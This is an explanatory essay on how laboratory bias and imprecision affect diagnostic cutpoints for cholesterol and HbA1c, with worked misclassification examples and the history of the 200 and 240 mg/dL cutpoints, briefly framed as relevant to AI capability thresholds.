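# How diagnostic cutpoints for cholesterol and HbA1c came to depend on agreement between laboratories, and what this implies for AI capability thresholds

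## What is a diagnostic cutpoint, and why does it need laboratories that agree?

A diagnostic cutpoint is the fixed value of a medical test at or above which a doctor puts a patient in a category such as "diabetes" or "high cholesterol". Expert committees publish each cutpoint as a single number for a whole country or the world. Thousands of laboratories, using equipment from dozens of manufacturers, produce the results that doctors compare with these numbers. Doctors can classify patients consistently only if different laboratories get nearly the same result from the same blood. AI developers have adopted similar thresholds. They specify in advance a level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required, and more than one organisation may measure whether a model has reached it.

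Suppose, using invented figures, that a nurse divides one tube of blood between two laboratories. Each measures HbA1c, a test for diabetes with a cutpoint of 6.5%. One laboratory reports 6.3% and the other 6.7%, so only the second result would lead to a diagnosis of diabetes. If the second laboratory's machine always reads high, a repeat test there will again give about 6.7% and appear to confirm the diagnosis.

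### What the two tests measure, and what doctors do with the results

Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached. Because red cells live for about 120 days, HbA1c reflects average glucose over several weeks, eight to 12 according to WHO's *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011). The patient does not need to fast, and a single meal hardly affects the result.

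The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) defines diabetes as an HbA1c of 6.5% or above and prediabetes as 5.7% to 6.4%. To be diagnosed with diabetes, a patient without clear symptoms needs two abnormal results, either from two different tests or from the same test on two occasions. When a result falls close to the cutpoint, the Association advises repeating the test in three to six months.

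Total cholesterol is the concentration of cholesterol, a fat-like substance, in blood serum, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Cholesterol travels in particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries 60 to 70% of it and contributes to the plaque that narrows arteries. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries 20 to 30%, and high HDL cholesterol is associated with a lower risk of heart disease. *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, describes how doctors were to treat patients under the 1993 guidelines of the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP), the federal programme that set the cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL. Below 200, a patient whose HDL was not low received general advice and another test within five years. Between 200 and 239, depending on HDL and other risk factors such as smoking, a patient either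 received dietary advice and a new appointment in a year or two or had a full lipoprotein analysis. At 240 or above, every patient had the analysis. The LDL result then determined whether the patient should start a diet and, if that failed, drugs, possibly for life.

Treatment no longer depends on total cholesterol in this way. The guideline described in the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) relies on LDL cholesterol and on a calculated ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, with risk categories that begin at 3%, 5% and 10%. Cholesterol is one of the inputs to that calculation, so a laboratory whose cholesterol results are too high can still move a patient into a higher risk category.

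### The vocabulary of measurement error

Laboratory scientists distinguish two faults that people commonly call "inaccuracy". The first is *bias*, a systematic difference from the correct value. GAO gives the example of an analyser that tests a specimen ten times and reads 220 mg/dL every time, when the true value is 200. The analyser has a bias of 10%, but because the ten results agree, someone who saw only those results would have no reason to suspect a problem.

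The second fault is *imprecision*, the random scatter of repeated results on one sample. If the true value is 200 and an analyser gives 194, 200 and 206, it has no bias, but any single result may be too high or too low. The usual measure of scatter is the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Here the standard deviation is 6 and the mean is 200, so the CV is 3%.

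When many laboratories measure the same sample, the same calculation gives the *between-laboratory CV*, which reflects both the laboratories' differing biases and their imprecision. This CV can still be large. Ćwiklińska and Fijałkowska (2025), in *Harmonisation of Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Results Obtained with Different Direct Methods*, analysed results from an international quality programme between 2020 and 2025 and found a median between-laboratory CV of 8.7% for methods that measure LDL cholesterol directly. With that CV, if results follow a bell curve around an average of 100 mg/dL, about a third of laboratories would report a value below 91 or above 109.

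*Total error* combines the two faults into one limit for a single result. The NCEP allowed a bias of 3% and a CV of 3%. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the limit is 3 + (1.96 × 3), or about 8.9%. Under this limit, 95 of 100 tests on a 200 mg/dL specimen should fall between 182.2 and 217.8 mg/dL.

Results also vary because a person's true level changes from day to day. This *biological variation* would exist even with a perfect assay (a laboratory method for measuring a substance). In the studies that GAO reviewed, it averaged 6.1% for total cholesterol, or about 12 mg/dL for someone whose level averages 200. In a study of weekly changes in 40 men, one man's level fell from nearly 300 mg/dL to just over 220 in seven days. Averaging results from different days divides both biological variation and the assay's imprecision by the square root of the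 number of tests. Averaging does not reduce bias, so the two-test rule for diabetes offers little protection in the split-tube example.

Bias can only be measured against a result that is accepted as correct. A *reference method* is the agreed procedure for producing that result. For cholesterol, it is the Abell-Kendall method, a slow manual procedure maintained by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If Abell-Kendall gives 200 mg/dL and a hospital analyser gives 210 mg/dL for the same sample, the analyser has a bias of 5%.

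Few laboratories can run such a method every day, so they connect their routine results to it by *traceability*, an unbroken chain of comparisons. CDC's *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004) describes one link in such a chain. A laboratory measures at least six fresh patient specimens, in duplicate, on three separate days, and ships frozen portions of the same specimens to a reference laboratory, which measures them by Abell-Kendall. To earn a certificate, valid for six months, the laboratory must show, among other things, a bias of no more than about 3% at both cutpoints, 200 and 240 mg/dL.

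*Standardization* means making different methods agree by adjusting them all to match one reference method. A manufacturer standardizes that hospital analyser by adjusting it to read 200 instead of 210. Laboratories don't all have to use the same machine, which matters because GAO reported 166 systems from 45 manufacturers for measuring total cholesterol on the American market in 1994.

### Risk has no step in it, but treatment does

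Risk rises gradually with cholesterol and HbA1c, without a sudden jump at the cutpoints of 240 mg/dL and 6.5%. Among some 361,000 men screened for a large American heart trial, those in the top tenth for cholesterol (about 263 mg/dL and up) were four times as likely to die of coronary heart disease as those in the bottom fifth (under 182), and risk rose across the range between them. The American Diabetes Association likewise describes the risk associated with HbA1c as continuous, extending below the prediabetes range and growing disproportionately towards the top of it. The point at which diabetic eye damage starts to become much more common might have offered a natural cutpoint, but it differed among the studies that WHO reviewed.

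A doctor, however, has to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a drug or order further tests. A cutpoint turns a graded risk into a decision of that kind, and it lets two doctors who have never met make the same decision about similar patients.

Disagreement between laboratories matters near a cutpoint, even if it makes little difference to any one patient's health. A person with an HbA1c of 6.4% and a person at 6.6% run almost the same risk, but they will be treated differently. A biased laboratory also shifts all of its patients' results in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out across a town or a region. Many people are near a cutpoint. A fairly poor measurement would still put a patient with a total cholesterol of 350 mg/dL in the right category, but the average American adult in the early 1990s was at about 205 mg/dL, just above the lower cutpoint.

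### How medicine managed while laboratories disagreed

For much of the twentieth century, laboratories' results disagreed, but doctors managed because they seldom compared a result with a number from outside the laboratory that produced it. Lorde, Elgharably and Kalaria (2023) write in *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* that most laboratories developed their assays in-house, for local populations, and judged results against their own "normal ranges", now called *reference ranges* or reference intervals. To set one, a laboratory typically tests a group of healthy people with its own method and takes the middle 95% of their results.

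This procedure also cancels out a consistent bias in a laboratory's results. If a laboratory's results are all 10% too high, its healthy volunteers' results are too, and so is the upper limit of the range. A patient's measured level, 1.1*x*, exceeds the measured limit, 1.1*L*, exactly when the true level *x* exceeds the true limit *L*, so the same patients are above the limit. Much the same happens when a doctor follows one patient over time in one laboratory. If the assay adds 20 mg/dL to every result, a true fall from 260 to 220 appears as a fall from 280 to 240, and the doctor still sees a drop of 40 with treatment. Lorde and colleagues consider tracking one patient the easier problem for this reason, though they warn that an assay can drift over months or years.

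In practice, local ranges protected patients less well than this. An audit of 96 British laboratories, cited by Lorde and colleagues, found lower limits for male testosterone ranging from 5.0 to 11.0 nmol/L. Only 8.3% of the laboratories had worked out a range from their own population, and half had taken the manufacturer's. Ranges can also make disagreement between assays worse. In a comparison of two companies' tests for an underactive thyroid, Roche's assay for the main hormone gave results 40% higher than Abbott's, yet Roche's upper limit was lower. Of 93 patients who had mild cases according to at least one assay, only 44% got the same diagnosis from both.

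A reference range describes what is common, and in a population with a lot of heart disease, a common cholesterol level may be dangerous. A tenth of the men in the heart-trial screening had cholesterol of about 263 mg/dL or more, so a range covering the middle 95% of them would have extended above 263 and included levels well above 240 as normal. Limits for lipids therefore come from disease outcomes, unlike the limits for most laboratory tests, as ADLM, a professional body for laboratory medicine, notes in its guidance. The evidence for these limits comes from large studies, and every laboratory then has to use the same number.

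When all laboratories share one cutpoint, the patient's result still carries the local laboratory's bias but the cutpoint does not, so the two errors no longer cancel. Lorde and colleagues note that a laboratory cannot use a local range to correct for bias in its HbA1c results, because WHO has set the cutpoint for everybody. Committees also could not assume that the problem was small. In the years when the cholesterol cutpoints appeared, *The Development of Definitive Methods for Organic Serum Constituents* (Welch, Cohen and colleagues, 1988), written at the US national measurement laboratory, reported that routine methods for the most common blood tests were generally biased relative to one another. WHO later endorsed HbA1c for diagnosis only on the condition that assays were standardized and strict quality checks were in place.

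### A cutpoint belongs to the scale of its evidence

In medicine, a cutpoint is tied to the measurement scale that researchers used when they gathered the evidence for it. A laboratory that wants to use the cutpoint has to match that scale, even if another scale gives results closer to the true chemical amount.

CDC gives this as the reason for its certification scheme. The cholesterol cutpoints came from national population studies whose assays followed the Abell-Kendall method, so a laboratory needs traceability to that method to classify patients by those cutpoints. The protocol also uses serum from a vein as its standard because the original studies did. In one large study that GAO describes, cholesterol measured about 7% higher in finger-prick blood than in blood from a vein on the same analyser, which would turn a reading of 230 mg/dL into 246.

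The Abell-Kendall method also picks up plant sterols and chemical precursors of cholesterol, and gives results about 2% higher than isotope dilution mass spectrometry, which comes closer to the real amount. Miida (2024), in *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing*, explains that mass spectrometry was already available when CDC set up its international network in 1988. CDC kept the older chemistry for continuity with the Framingham Study, which had linked cholesterol to heart disease, and with the drug trial that had shown the benefit of lowering it. A patient at exactly 240 mg/dL by Abell-Kendall would be near 235 by mass spectrometry, and so would move from "high" to "borderline high" with no change in the blood. This difference is smaller than the 3% bias that the NCEP allowed.

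For HbA1c the gap is far too large to ignore. Two scales exist. One belongs to the NGSP, the US programme that certifies HbA1c methods against the scale of the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which linked HbA1c to the complications of diabetes. The other comes from the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC), whose reference laboratories calibrate with mixtures of purified haemoglobin fractions. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* calls the IFCC results "accuracy-based" and credits its own with a direct link to clinical outcomes. The IFCC results run 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. With both in per cent, the relation is

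NGSP = 0.9148 × IFCC + 2.152

so the 6.5% cutpoint corresponds to about 4.75% on the IFCC scale. Had laboratories switched to IFCC percentages while doctors went on using 6.5%, the effective cutpoint would have risen to about 8.1% in NGSP terms, and everyone between 6.5% and 8.1% would have gone without a diagnosis on this test. The more accurate scale would have produced the worse decisions. Since 2007 the IFCC has recommended different units, millimoles per mole, partly so that nobody confuses the two, and in those units the same cutpoint is 48.

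As the conversion shows, a cutpoint can move to a new scale if somebody has measured how the two scales relate and keeps checking that the relation holds. Another option is to leave an assay as it is and change its cutpoint. Lorde and colleagues describe a case from testing for Cushing's syndrome, an excess of the hormone cortisol, where the standard cutpoint is 50 nmol/L. Abbott's assay read so low that 19.2% of patients would have missed a second test they needed, so the researchers suggested a cutpoint of 31.2 nmol/L for that assay. This is workable for one assay, but with 166 systems on the market it would replace a single number with a long table of cutpoints.

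The move is only partly complete for cholesterol. CDC now runs both reference procedures for total cholesterol. Miida writes that switching to mass spectrometry for the LDL and HDL fractions still requires data on how far the two methods differ, and that the epidemiologists and clinicians who use the numbers must then agree to the switch.

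## How does a small bias turn into misclassified patients?

A doctor who compares a biased result with a published cutpoint is unknowingly using a different cutpoint. Suppose a cholesterol method has a proportional bias *b*, so that a patient whose true level is *x* gets a reading of (1 + *b*)*x*. The patient counts as "high" when that reading reaches the cutpoint *C*:

(1 + b) × x ≥ C, which is the same as x ≥ C / (1 + b)

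If a laboratory's cholesterol results run 5% high, a cutpoint of 240 mg/dL has an effective value of 240/1.05, or about 229 mg/dL. Everyone with a true level between 229 and 240 is then wrongly labeled "high cholesterol". If the results run 5% low, the effective cutpoint is 240/0.95, or about 253 mg/dL, and people with true levels between 240 and 253 don't get the label when they should. Hyltoft Petersen, Groth and de Verdier (1993) give the general rule in *Guidelines for Assessing Analytical Quality Requirements* that a bias has the same effect as moving the cutpoint in the opposite direction.

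To find out how many people this affects, one needs to know how cholesterol is distributed. Take an illustrative population that follows a bell curve with a mean of 205 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 42. An effective cutpoint of 229 lies (229 − 205)/42, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean, and 28.7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for other biases gives:

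| Bias | Effective cutpoint (mg/dL) | Share labelled high |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 253 | 12.8% |
| −3% | 247 | 15.6% |
| None | 240 | 20.2% |
| +3% | 233 | 25.2% |
| +5% | 229 | 28.7% |

The NCEP allowed a bias of 3%, so two laboratories could both meet its limit with one reading 3% low and the other 3% high. Based on the rows for 3%, in a town of 10,000 adults with this distribution, the second laboratory would label about 960 more people as high than the first.

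Cholesterol levels only approximately follow a bell curve, with a longer tail on the high side. The National Cholesterol Education Program's *Lipid Reference Values*, drawn from a 1988–94 national survey, gives a median of 201 mg/dL for women, with the 5th percentile 58 mg/dL lower and the 95th 83 mg/dL higher. Interpolating between the published percentiles puts about 18% of men above 240 mg/dL. A bias of +5% would raise that share to about 25%, and a bias of −5% would lower it to about 11%. For women, the same biases would change the share from about 21% to 28% or 14%. A bell curve is slightly off on the share of people above 240 but about right on how much a bias changes it.

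### Crowding near the cutpoint

The number of people a bias misclassifies is roughly the width of the band between the true and effective cutpoints multiplied by the number of people per mg/dL in that band. With a bias of +5%, the band below 240 mg/dL is about 11 mg/dL wide, and each mg/dL holds about 0.75% of the illustrative population, which gives the 8.5 percentage points in the table. If the cutpoint were 350 mg/dL, the same bias would produce a wider band, about 17 mg/dL, but would misclassify fewer than one person in 1,000 because hardly anyone has a level that high.

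For the same reason, a biased machine misclassifies a larger share of patients in some groups than in others. In the survey, women aged 65 to 74 had a median of 232 mg/dL, close to the upper cutpoint, and a bias of +5% would wrongly move about 10 in every 100 into the high category. Men aged 20 to 34 had a median of 183 mg/dL, and the same bias would wrongly move about four in every 100.

Klee (1995), in *Analytic Performance Goals Based on Direct Effect of Analytic Bias*, gives an example from another test, serum calcium, which doctors use to look for tumours of the parathyroid glands. At a cutpoint of 10.2 mg/dL, 98% of healthy people fall below the cutpoint and 99% of patients with such a tumour fall at or above it. An upward bias of 0.3 mg/dL, about 3%, reduces the share of healthy people below the cutpoint from 98% to 92%. The test catches less than one percentage point more of the tumours,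 since nearly all those patients were already above the cutpoint. Doctors test about 300 people for every case they find, so the false alarms per case rise from about six to about 24.

Klee observes that specialists often notice such a shift before the laboratory's own quality checks detect it, because unusually many patients start to exceed the cutpoint. He proposes a limit for bias based on this effect. A laboratory takes 20 consecutive batches of about 1,000 results from a period when the assay was sound, finds the percentage of patients beyond the cutpoint in each batch, and calculates the standard deviation across batches. Bias may move this percentage by at most one standard deviation. For calcium, the limit is 0.08 mg/dL, less than 1% of the cutpoint.

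### Why scatter does less harm than bias

Imprecision pushes some results up and others down, so many of its effects on the total cancel. It also combines with the natural spread of the population by the sum of squares:

total SD = √(population SD² + assay SD²)

As Klee points out, even an assay whose standard deviation is half that of the population widens the spread of results by only 12%. A cholesterol assay with a CV of 3% has a standard deviation of about 7 mg/dL at the cutpoint. In the illustrative population, this imprecision widens the spread from 42 to 42.6 mg/dL and raises the share labelled high from 20.2% to 20.6%.

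Individual patients still get wrong results. In the same example, about 2.1 people in every 100 are wrongly labelled high and about 1.8 are missed. The numbers differ because the cutpoint lies above the average, so more people are just below it than just above. *Estimating an Individual's True Cholesterol Level and Response to Intervention* (Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues, 1991) explains the effect with simple numbers. If 100 people are truly just below a cutpoint, 10 are truly just above it, and one in ten of each group gets a reading on the wrong side, then ten people cross upwards and one crosses downwards. Of the 19 people with high readings, ten are truly below the cutpoint.

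If a doctor tests those 19 again, their average will fall, although nothing about them has changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It appears whenever a programme retests only the people with high first results. In an English screening programme, for instance, 21.1% of 394 people whose first HbA1c indicated diabetes were below the cutpoint about 40 days later (Bachmann, Lewis and colleagues, *Determinants of diagnostic discordance for non-diabetic hyperglycaemia and type 2 diabetes*).

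### One limit for two faults

A clinical laboratory usually measures a patient's sample only once, so the result includes both the method's bias and its scatter. *Total error* limits exist for this reason, according to *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*. The NCEP's limit of about 8.9% is the maximum permitted bias, 3%, plus 1.96 times the maximum permitted scatter, also 3%.

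A laboratory that meets both of the NCEP's requirements does slightly better than the 95 results in 100 that GAO gives for this limit. About 97.5% of its results are within the limits even with the full 3% bias, because results then fall outside on one side only, and 99.7% are within them with no bias.

However, a single limit on total error lets a laboratory use up the whole allowance on bias. The College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2012), which runs comparison surveys for laboratories, calculated what this would do to cholesterol results. A method with a bias of 9% and no scatter would misclassify 34% of patients. A method with a bias of 3% and a CV of 3% has the same total error by CAP's formula, which adds the bias to twice the CV, but would misclassify only 13%. Bias accounts for most of that 13% too, since a bias of 3% with no scatter already gives 11%. Counting errors at both 200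 and 240 mg/dL in the illustrative population gives almost the same figure, 10.5%.

*Performance criteria based on true and false classification and clinical outcomes* (Hyltoft Petersen, 2015) concludes that bodies which set quality requirements should state separate limits for bias and imprecision. The NCEP did so, but the US rules for checking laboratories under a 1988 law had only one limit, 10% in either direction. In Hyltoft Petersen's model, a cholesterol method that used this whole allowance as bias could wrongly label anywhere from none to 13.6% of people as high. The NCEP's allowances have long outlasted the treatment guideline they served. *Reducing Lipid Panel Error Allowances to Improve the Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk* (2023) reports that they had not changed in almost three decades.

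### What a second test can and cannot correct

A doctor who doubts a result usually orders another test. Suppose a patient's true HbA1c is 6.4%, just under the diabetes cutpoint of 6.5%, and the assay has a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points (a CV of about 2%). Suppose also that test errors are independent, the patient's true level stays constant, and the doctor compares unrounded results with the cutpoint.

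In an unbiased laboratory, the cutpoint lies 0.1/0.13, or 0.77, standard deviations above the patient's true level. A single test therefore reads 6.5% or more about 22% of the time. The chance of two such readings in a row is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, so the rule requiring two abnormal results prevents most of the false diagnoses.

Now give the laboratory a bias of +0.2 percentage points. Its readings for this patient centre on 6.6%, and a single test reaches the cutpoint about 78% of the time. Two in a row do so 61% of the time. Averaging the results instead makes matters worse:

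| Rule for diagnosing diabetes | Unbiased laboratory | Bias of +0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 6.5% or above | 22% | 78% |
| Two tests, both at 6.5% or above | 5% | 61% |
| Average of two tests at 6.5% or above | 14% | 86% |
| Average of four tests at 6.5% or above | 6% | 94% |

More tests bring the average closer to the true level of 6.4% in the unbiased laboratory, but closer to 6.6% in the biased one, where the doctor grows more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The two-test rule lowers the chance of that diagnosis from 78% to 61%, but a patient with a true level of 6.6%, who does have diabetes by this criterion, has the same 61% chance of two high readings in an unbiased laboratory. However many times the test is repeated on the biased machine, the results can't distinguish the first patient from the second.

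Sending the second sample to another laboratory can reduce misclassification. If that laboratory has no bias, the chance that both tests reach 6.5% is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 17%. This works only if the two laboratories have different biases, and laboratories that use the same manufacturer's machine and calibration may have the same bias.

Checks that compare a patient's results with one another miss bias too. The NCEP advised doctors to order a third cholesterol test when two results differed by 30 mg/dL or more. GAO describes a refinement that uses the *relative range*, which is the difference between two results divided by their mean. A third test is needed if the relative range is above 0.16. Results of 240 and 200 mg/dL give 40/220, or 0.18, which is over the limit. On a machine with a bias of +5%, the same results would be 252 and 210, and the relative range would still be 0.18 (42/231).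 The bias raises both results by the same percentage, so it cancels out of the ratio whatever its size.

### The patient's own level moves as well

The HbA1c example held the patient still. For cholesterol, the day-to-day change in a person's level is larger than the scatter of a good assay, and GAO added it to the total error formula. Biological variation of 6.1% combines with the assay's 3% by the sum of squares, while bias stays outside the square root:

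3 + 1.96 × √(3² + 6.1²) ≈ 16%

A person with a true average of 240 mg/dL could therefore get a reading anywhere from 201 to 279 on a single test, even from a laboratory that meets every NCEP requirement. That range extends from the bottom of the borderline category to well into the high category.

Averaging results from two visits shrinks the square-root term but not the bias. The total drops to about 12% and the range narrows to 210–270 mg/dL. Four visits would narrow it to about 217–263, and an unlimited number would still leave 233–247 because of the 3% bias in either direction. The visits have to fall on different days, because measuring one tube of blood twice reduces only the assay's scatter.

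Better laboratories can't remove biological variation. Even with a perfect assay, this person's readings would still range from 211 to 269 mg/dL. One study in GAO's review measured 20 people every week for four weeks. Forty per cent moved into or out of a risk category, and 10% moved all the way between "desirable" and "high".

Some biological changes affect many people at once and behave more like a bias. Total cholesterol averages 2.5% higher in winter than in summer. Averaging measurements from two January visits will not remove this difference, and a winter screening campaign will label more people as high than the same campaign in July.

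GAO calculated its ranges from a known true level, but a doctor has only the reading and needs to estimate the true level. Irwig and colleagues estimate it as a weighted average of the patient's reading and the mean for people of the same age and sex, giving more weight to whichever is less variable. For a young adult with a single reading of about 350 mg/dL, the estimated true level is about 320.

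The method also gives the chance that a patient is on the wrong side of a cutpoint. After one reading of about 190 mg/dL, a young adult has a 26% chance of a true level above 200. An older woman with the same reading has a 42% chance, because women of her age have higher levels on average. With the mean of three readings, a patient more than 15 mg/dL from a cutpoint generally has less than a 10% chance of being on the wrong side. But Irwig and colleagues considered only random variation. A 5% bias at the upper cutpoint is 12 mg/dL, which would use up most of the 15 mg/dL margin.

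HbA1c varies much less within one person than cholesterol does. Chai, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes*, put its biological variation at 1.8%. By a common rule of thumb, an assay's CV should be at most three quarters of the biological variation, or about 1.4% for HbA1c, and Chai and colleagues write that routine methods cannot meet a limit this strict. Uncertainty about a patient's HbA1c category therefore comes mostly from the assay, whereas for cholesterol it comes mainly from changes in the patient's level.

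### Modelling a whole screening programme

Hyltoft Petersen and colleagues describe a method for extending such calculations from one patient to everyone a programme tests. An analyst chooses a countable outcome, such as the fraction of people misclassified, and calculates it for a laboratory with no error. The analyst then recalculates it with bias and imprecision added, first separately and then together. Once clinicians decide how much misclassification they will accept, the results show the largest combinations of bias and imprecision a laboratory may have.

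The calculation depends on the kind of condition being tested for. Patients with a parathyroid tumour form a separate group from healthy people, but the two groups' calcium levels overlap a little, so even a perfect assay misclassifies some people. Cholesterol screening, by contrast, deals with one continuous population in which risk rises gradually. The cutpoint alone defines whose true average is "high", so all misclassification in this model comes from biological variation, bias or imprecision.

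Hyltoft Petersen later applied the model to both of the tests discussed here, using logarithms of the results to allow for the skewed distributions. For HbA1c he started with a carefully selected healthy population and calculated how many of its members would reach the diabetes cutpoint:

| Laboratory | One test | Two tests, both high |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, no imprecision | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Imprecision of 5% | 1.04% | 0.19% |
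| Bias of +5% | 1.83% | 0.86% |

The percentages are low because few healthy people have levels near the cutpoint. These biases are percentages of values in IFCC units, so a 5% bias at the cutpoint of 48 mmol/mol is 2.4 mmol/mol, or about 0.2 percentage points on the NGSP scale, which is the bias in the worked example. A second test removes nearly all the harm from imprecision. It halves the false positives from bias, but it more than halves the error-free laboratory's, so the biased laboratory still produces nearly six times as many. Each additional 2% of upward bias roughly doubles the number of false positives.

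The cholesterol version used results from a large hospital laboratory, so it describes patients rather than the general public. Without analytical error, a second test reduced false positives from 4.47% to 1.21% of those tested. With a bias of +5%, two tests gave 5.30% false positives, more than a single test without analytical error.

Hyltoft Petersen counted only false positives, which makes the two-test rule look better than it is. The rule also misses more people whose true level is above the cutpoint than a single test does. For example, a patient whose true level is at the cutpoint has a 50% chance of a high reading on one test but a 25% chance of high readings on both.

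Chai and colleagues simulated how assay bias produces both missed cases and false positives, using the HbA1c results of 3,326 adults in Singapore with no history of diabetes. They treated each result as that person's true level and generated 10,000 random repeat results around it. With an assay CV of 2%, a single unbiased test correctly classified 89.7% of the people whose level was in the diabetic range. A bias of −3%, about 0.2 percentage points at the cutpoint, reduced this to 74.9%. A bias of +2.5% raised it to 97%, but also raised the share of people with levels of 6.0% to 6.4% who were wrongly placed in the diabetic range from 6.3% to 19.6%.

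Chai and colleagues also simulated averaging repeated tests from a less precise assay, with a CV of 3.5%. Averaging three tests identified 92% of people in the diabetic range, against 87.1% for a single test, and halved the wrong diagnoses among people at 6.0% to 6.4%. These runs assumed an unbiased laboratory, where averaging works best. They also treated one survey result per person as the truth, although that result had its own error. Neither simplification affects the comparison between biases, in which a shift of 0.2 percentage points or less exchanged missed diagnoses for false ones. A bias of this size is enough to change the balance between the two errors that a committee chose when it set the cutpoint.

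## Where did 200 and 240 mg/dL come from, and were laboratories ready for them?

In December 1984, a consensus conference of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set cholesterol cutpoints for American doctors that varied by age. In October 1987, the Adult Treatment Panel of the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP) replaced them with 200 and 240 mg/dL for all adults. Three months later, another NCEP panel reported that American laboratories did not yet measure cholesterol reliably.

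### From percentiles to two fixed numbers

The 1984 conference defined risk by rank. As Nichols (1988), in *Management of Elevated Serum Cholesterol in a University-Based Family Practice*, explains, people above the 90th percentile for their age were at high risk and people between the 75th and 90th were at moderate risk. The percentiles came from the Lipid Research Clinics, a research programme that had measured cholesterol across the country. Vivier, Dietrich and Witters (1988), in *Management of Elevated Cholesterol Levels by New Hampshire Primary Care Physicians*, list the rounded values, which appear here beside the ones that replaced them (all in mg/dL):

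| Age | 1984, moderate risk from | 1984, high risk from | 1987, borderline high from | 1987, high from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 200 | 220 | 200 | 240 |
| 30–39 | 220 | 240 | 200 | 240 |
| 40 and over | 240 | 260 | 200 | 240 |

Some writers call the first set the 1985 values because the conference statement, *Consensus conference. Lowering blood cholesterol to prevent heart disease* (1985), appeared that April.

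The conference's fixed numbers came from other laboratories, so a laboratory could not offset its own bias as it could with a local reference range. A laboratory whose results were biased high would already have classified too many people as high risk under the 1984 values.

The Adult Treatment Panel kept fixed cutpoints but stopped varying them by age. In the *Report of the National Cholesterol Education Program Expert Panel* (1988), it classified a level below 200 mg/dL as "desirable", 200 to 239 as "borderline high" and 240 or more as "high" for everyone aged 20 and over. The high-risk cutpoint thus fell by 20 mg/dL for people aged 40 and over, stayed the same for people in their thirties and rose by 20 mg/dL for people in their twenties.

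Lowering the high-risk cutpoint for older people from 260 to 240 mg/dL brought in many new patients. Among people aged 65 to 74, it raised the share classified as high risk from 18% to about 30% of men and from 34% to about 50% of women, according to *Costs and Effectiveness of Cholesterol Screening in the Elderly* (Garber, Littenberg and colleagues, 1989), a study for the US Congress. Interpolating from the national survey reprinted in that study gives about 7% of men aged 20 to 24 with levels above 240, compared with about 37% of men aged 45 to 54. The median for all adults was a little over 200, so more than half of adults had levels above the "desirable" range.

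The new scheme also doubled the width of the middle category, from 20 mg/dL to 40. Whether or not the panel intended it, this made disagreement between laboratories less likely to move a patient from the top category to the bottom one. In 1986 the between-laboratory CV was 6.2%. If results followed a bell curve around the true value, about one laboratory in nine would have read a specimen at exactly 260 mg/dL as below 240. Under the 1984 values, that error would have moved a 50-year-old from high risk to below moderate risk. The equivalent error under the new scheme was to read a specimen at 240 as below 200, and only about four laboratories in 1,000 would have made it.

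Few doctors were using either set of numbers. Vivier and colleagues surveyed 108 family doctors and general internists in New Hampshire in late 1986, and 47% set the high-risk threshold for patients aged 40 to 59 at 300 mg/dL or more. The researchers counted a doctor as agreeing with the NIH if the doctor's figure was within 20 mg/dL of the official one, partly because doctors were unsure how precise the laboratory test was.

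Nichols studied doctors at a university clinic in Los Angeles, where the laboratory still printed a normal range of 140 to 270 mg/dL on its result sheets and highlighted only results outside it. Among 88 patients in their thirties with levels of about 220 or more, doctors had treated 12 of the 16 above 270, but only 18 of the 72 below. In a questionnaire, the clinic's doctors said that treatment should begin at 230, on average. Treatment became more common as cholesterol rose in any case, so the printed limit probably explains only part of the difference. Still, a published cutpoint could have little effect while laboratories printed a different one.

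### The evidence behind the numbers

The consensus conference followed the results of the Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, which gave 3,806 middle-aged men either the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine or a placebo. GAO reports that after 7.4 years, 7% of the men on the drug had had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, against 8.6% on placebo, a relative reduction of 19%. The trial was good evidence that lowering cholesterol helps, but poor evidence about the level at which to start lowering it, because every man began above 265 mg/dL, well above both 200 and 240, and the average was 280.

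To set the cutpoints, the panel relied largely on studies that measured people's cholesterol and then counted deaths. The largest was an analysis of the 361,662 men screened for the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial (MRFIT), the heart trial mentioned earlier. It was published in 1986, after the consensus conference and in time for the Adult Treatment Panel. The analysts divided the men into twenty groups by cholesterol level and plotted each group's death rate over six years. Coronary death rates rose smoothly from group to group, and more steeply at higher cholesterol levels. Garber and colleagues describe the pattern across several such studies of middle-aged men as approximately exponential.

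An exponential curve has no step, and a rough calculation shows how little happens at any one number. Take the fourfold difference in coronary deaths between the top tenth of the men and the bottom fifth, and suppose that typical members of those two groups were about 120 mg/dL apart. The risk then grows by a constant factor for each extra mg/dL:

4^(1/120) ≈ 1.012

Going from 239 to 240 mg/dL raises the risk by about 1.2%, as does going from 199 to 200 or from 219 to 220. How one draws the axes of a graph determines where the curve seems to bend, which may be somewhere past 200.

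Other studies showed no better place to draw a line. In the Whitehall study, ten-year coronary mortality rose from 2.85% in the lowest fifth for cholesterol to 3.44% in the next and 5.37% in the highest. Deaths from all causes did have a low point, but among Israeli civil servants it was between 177 and 187 mg/dL, not at 200. Researchers disagreed about why mortality rose again below that range, and one explanation was that undetected cancer lowers cholesterol.

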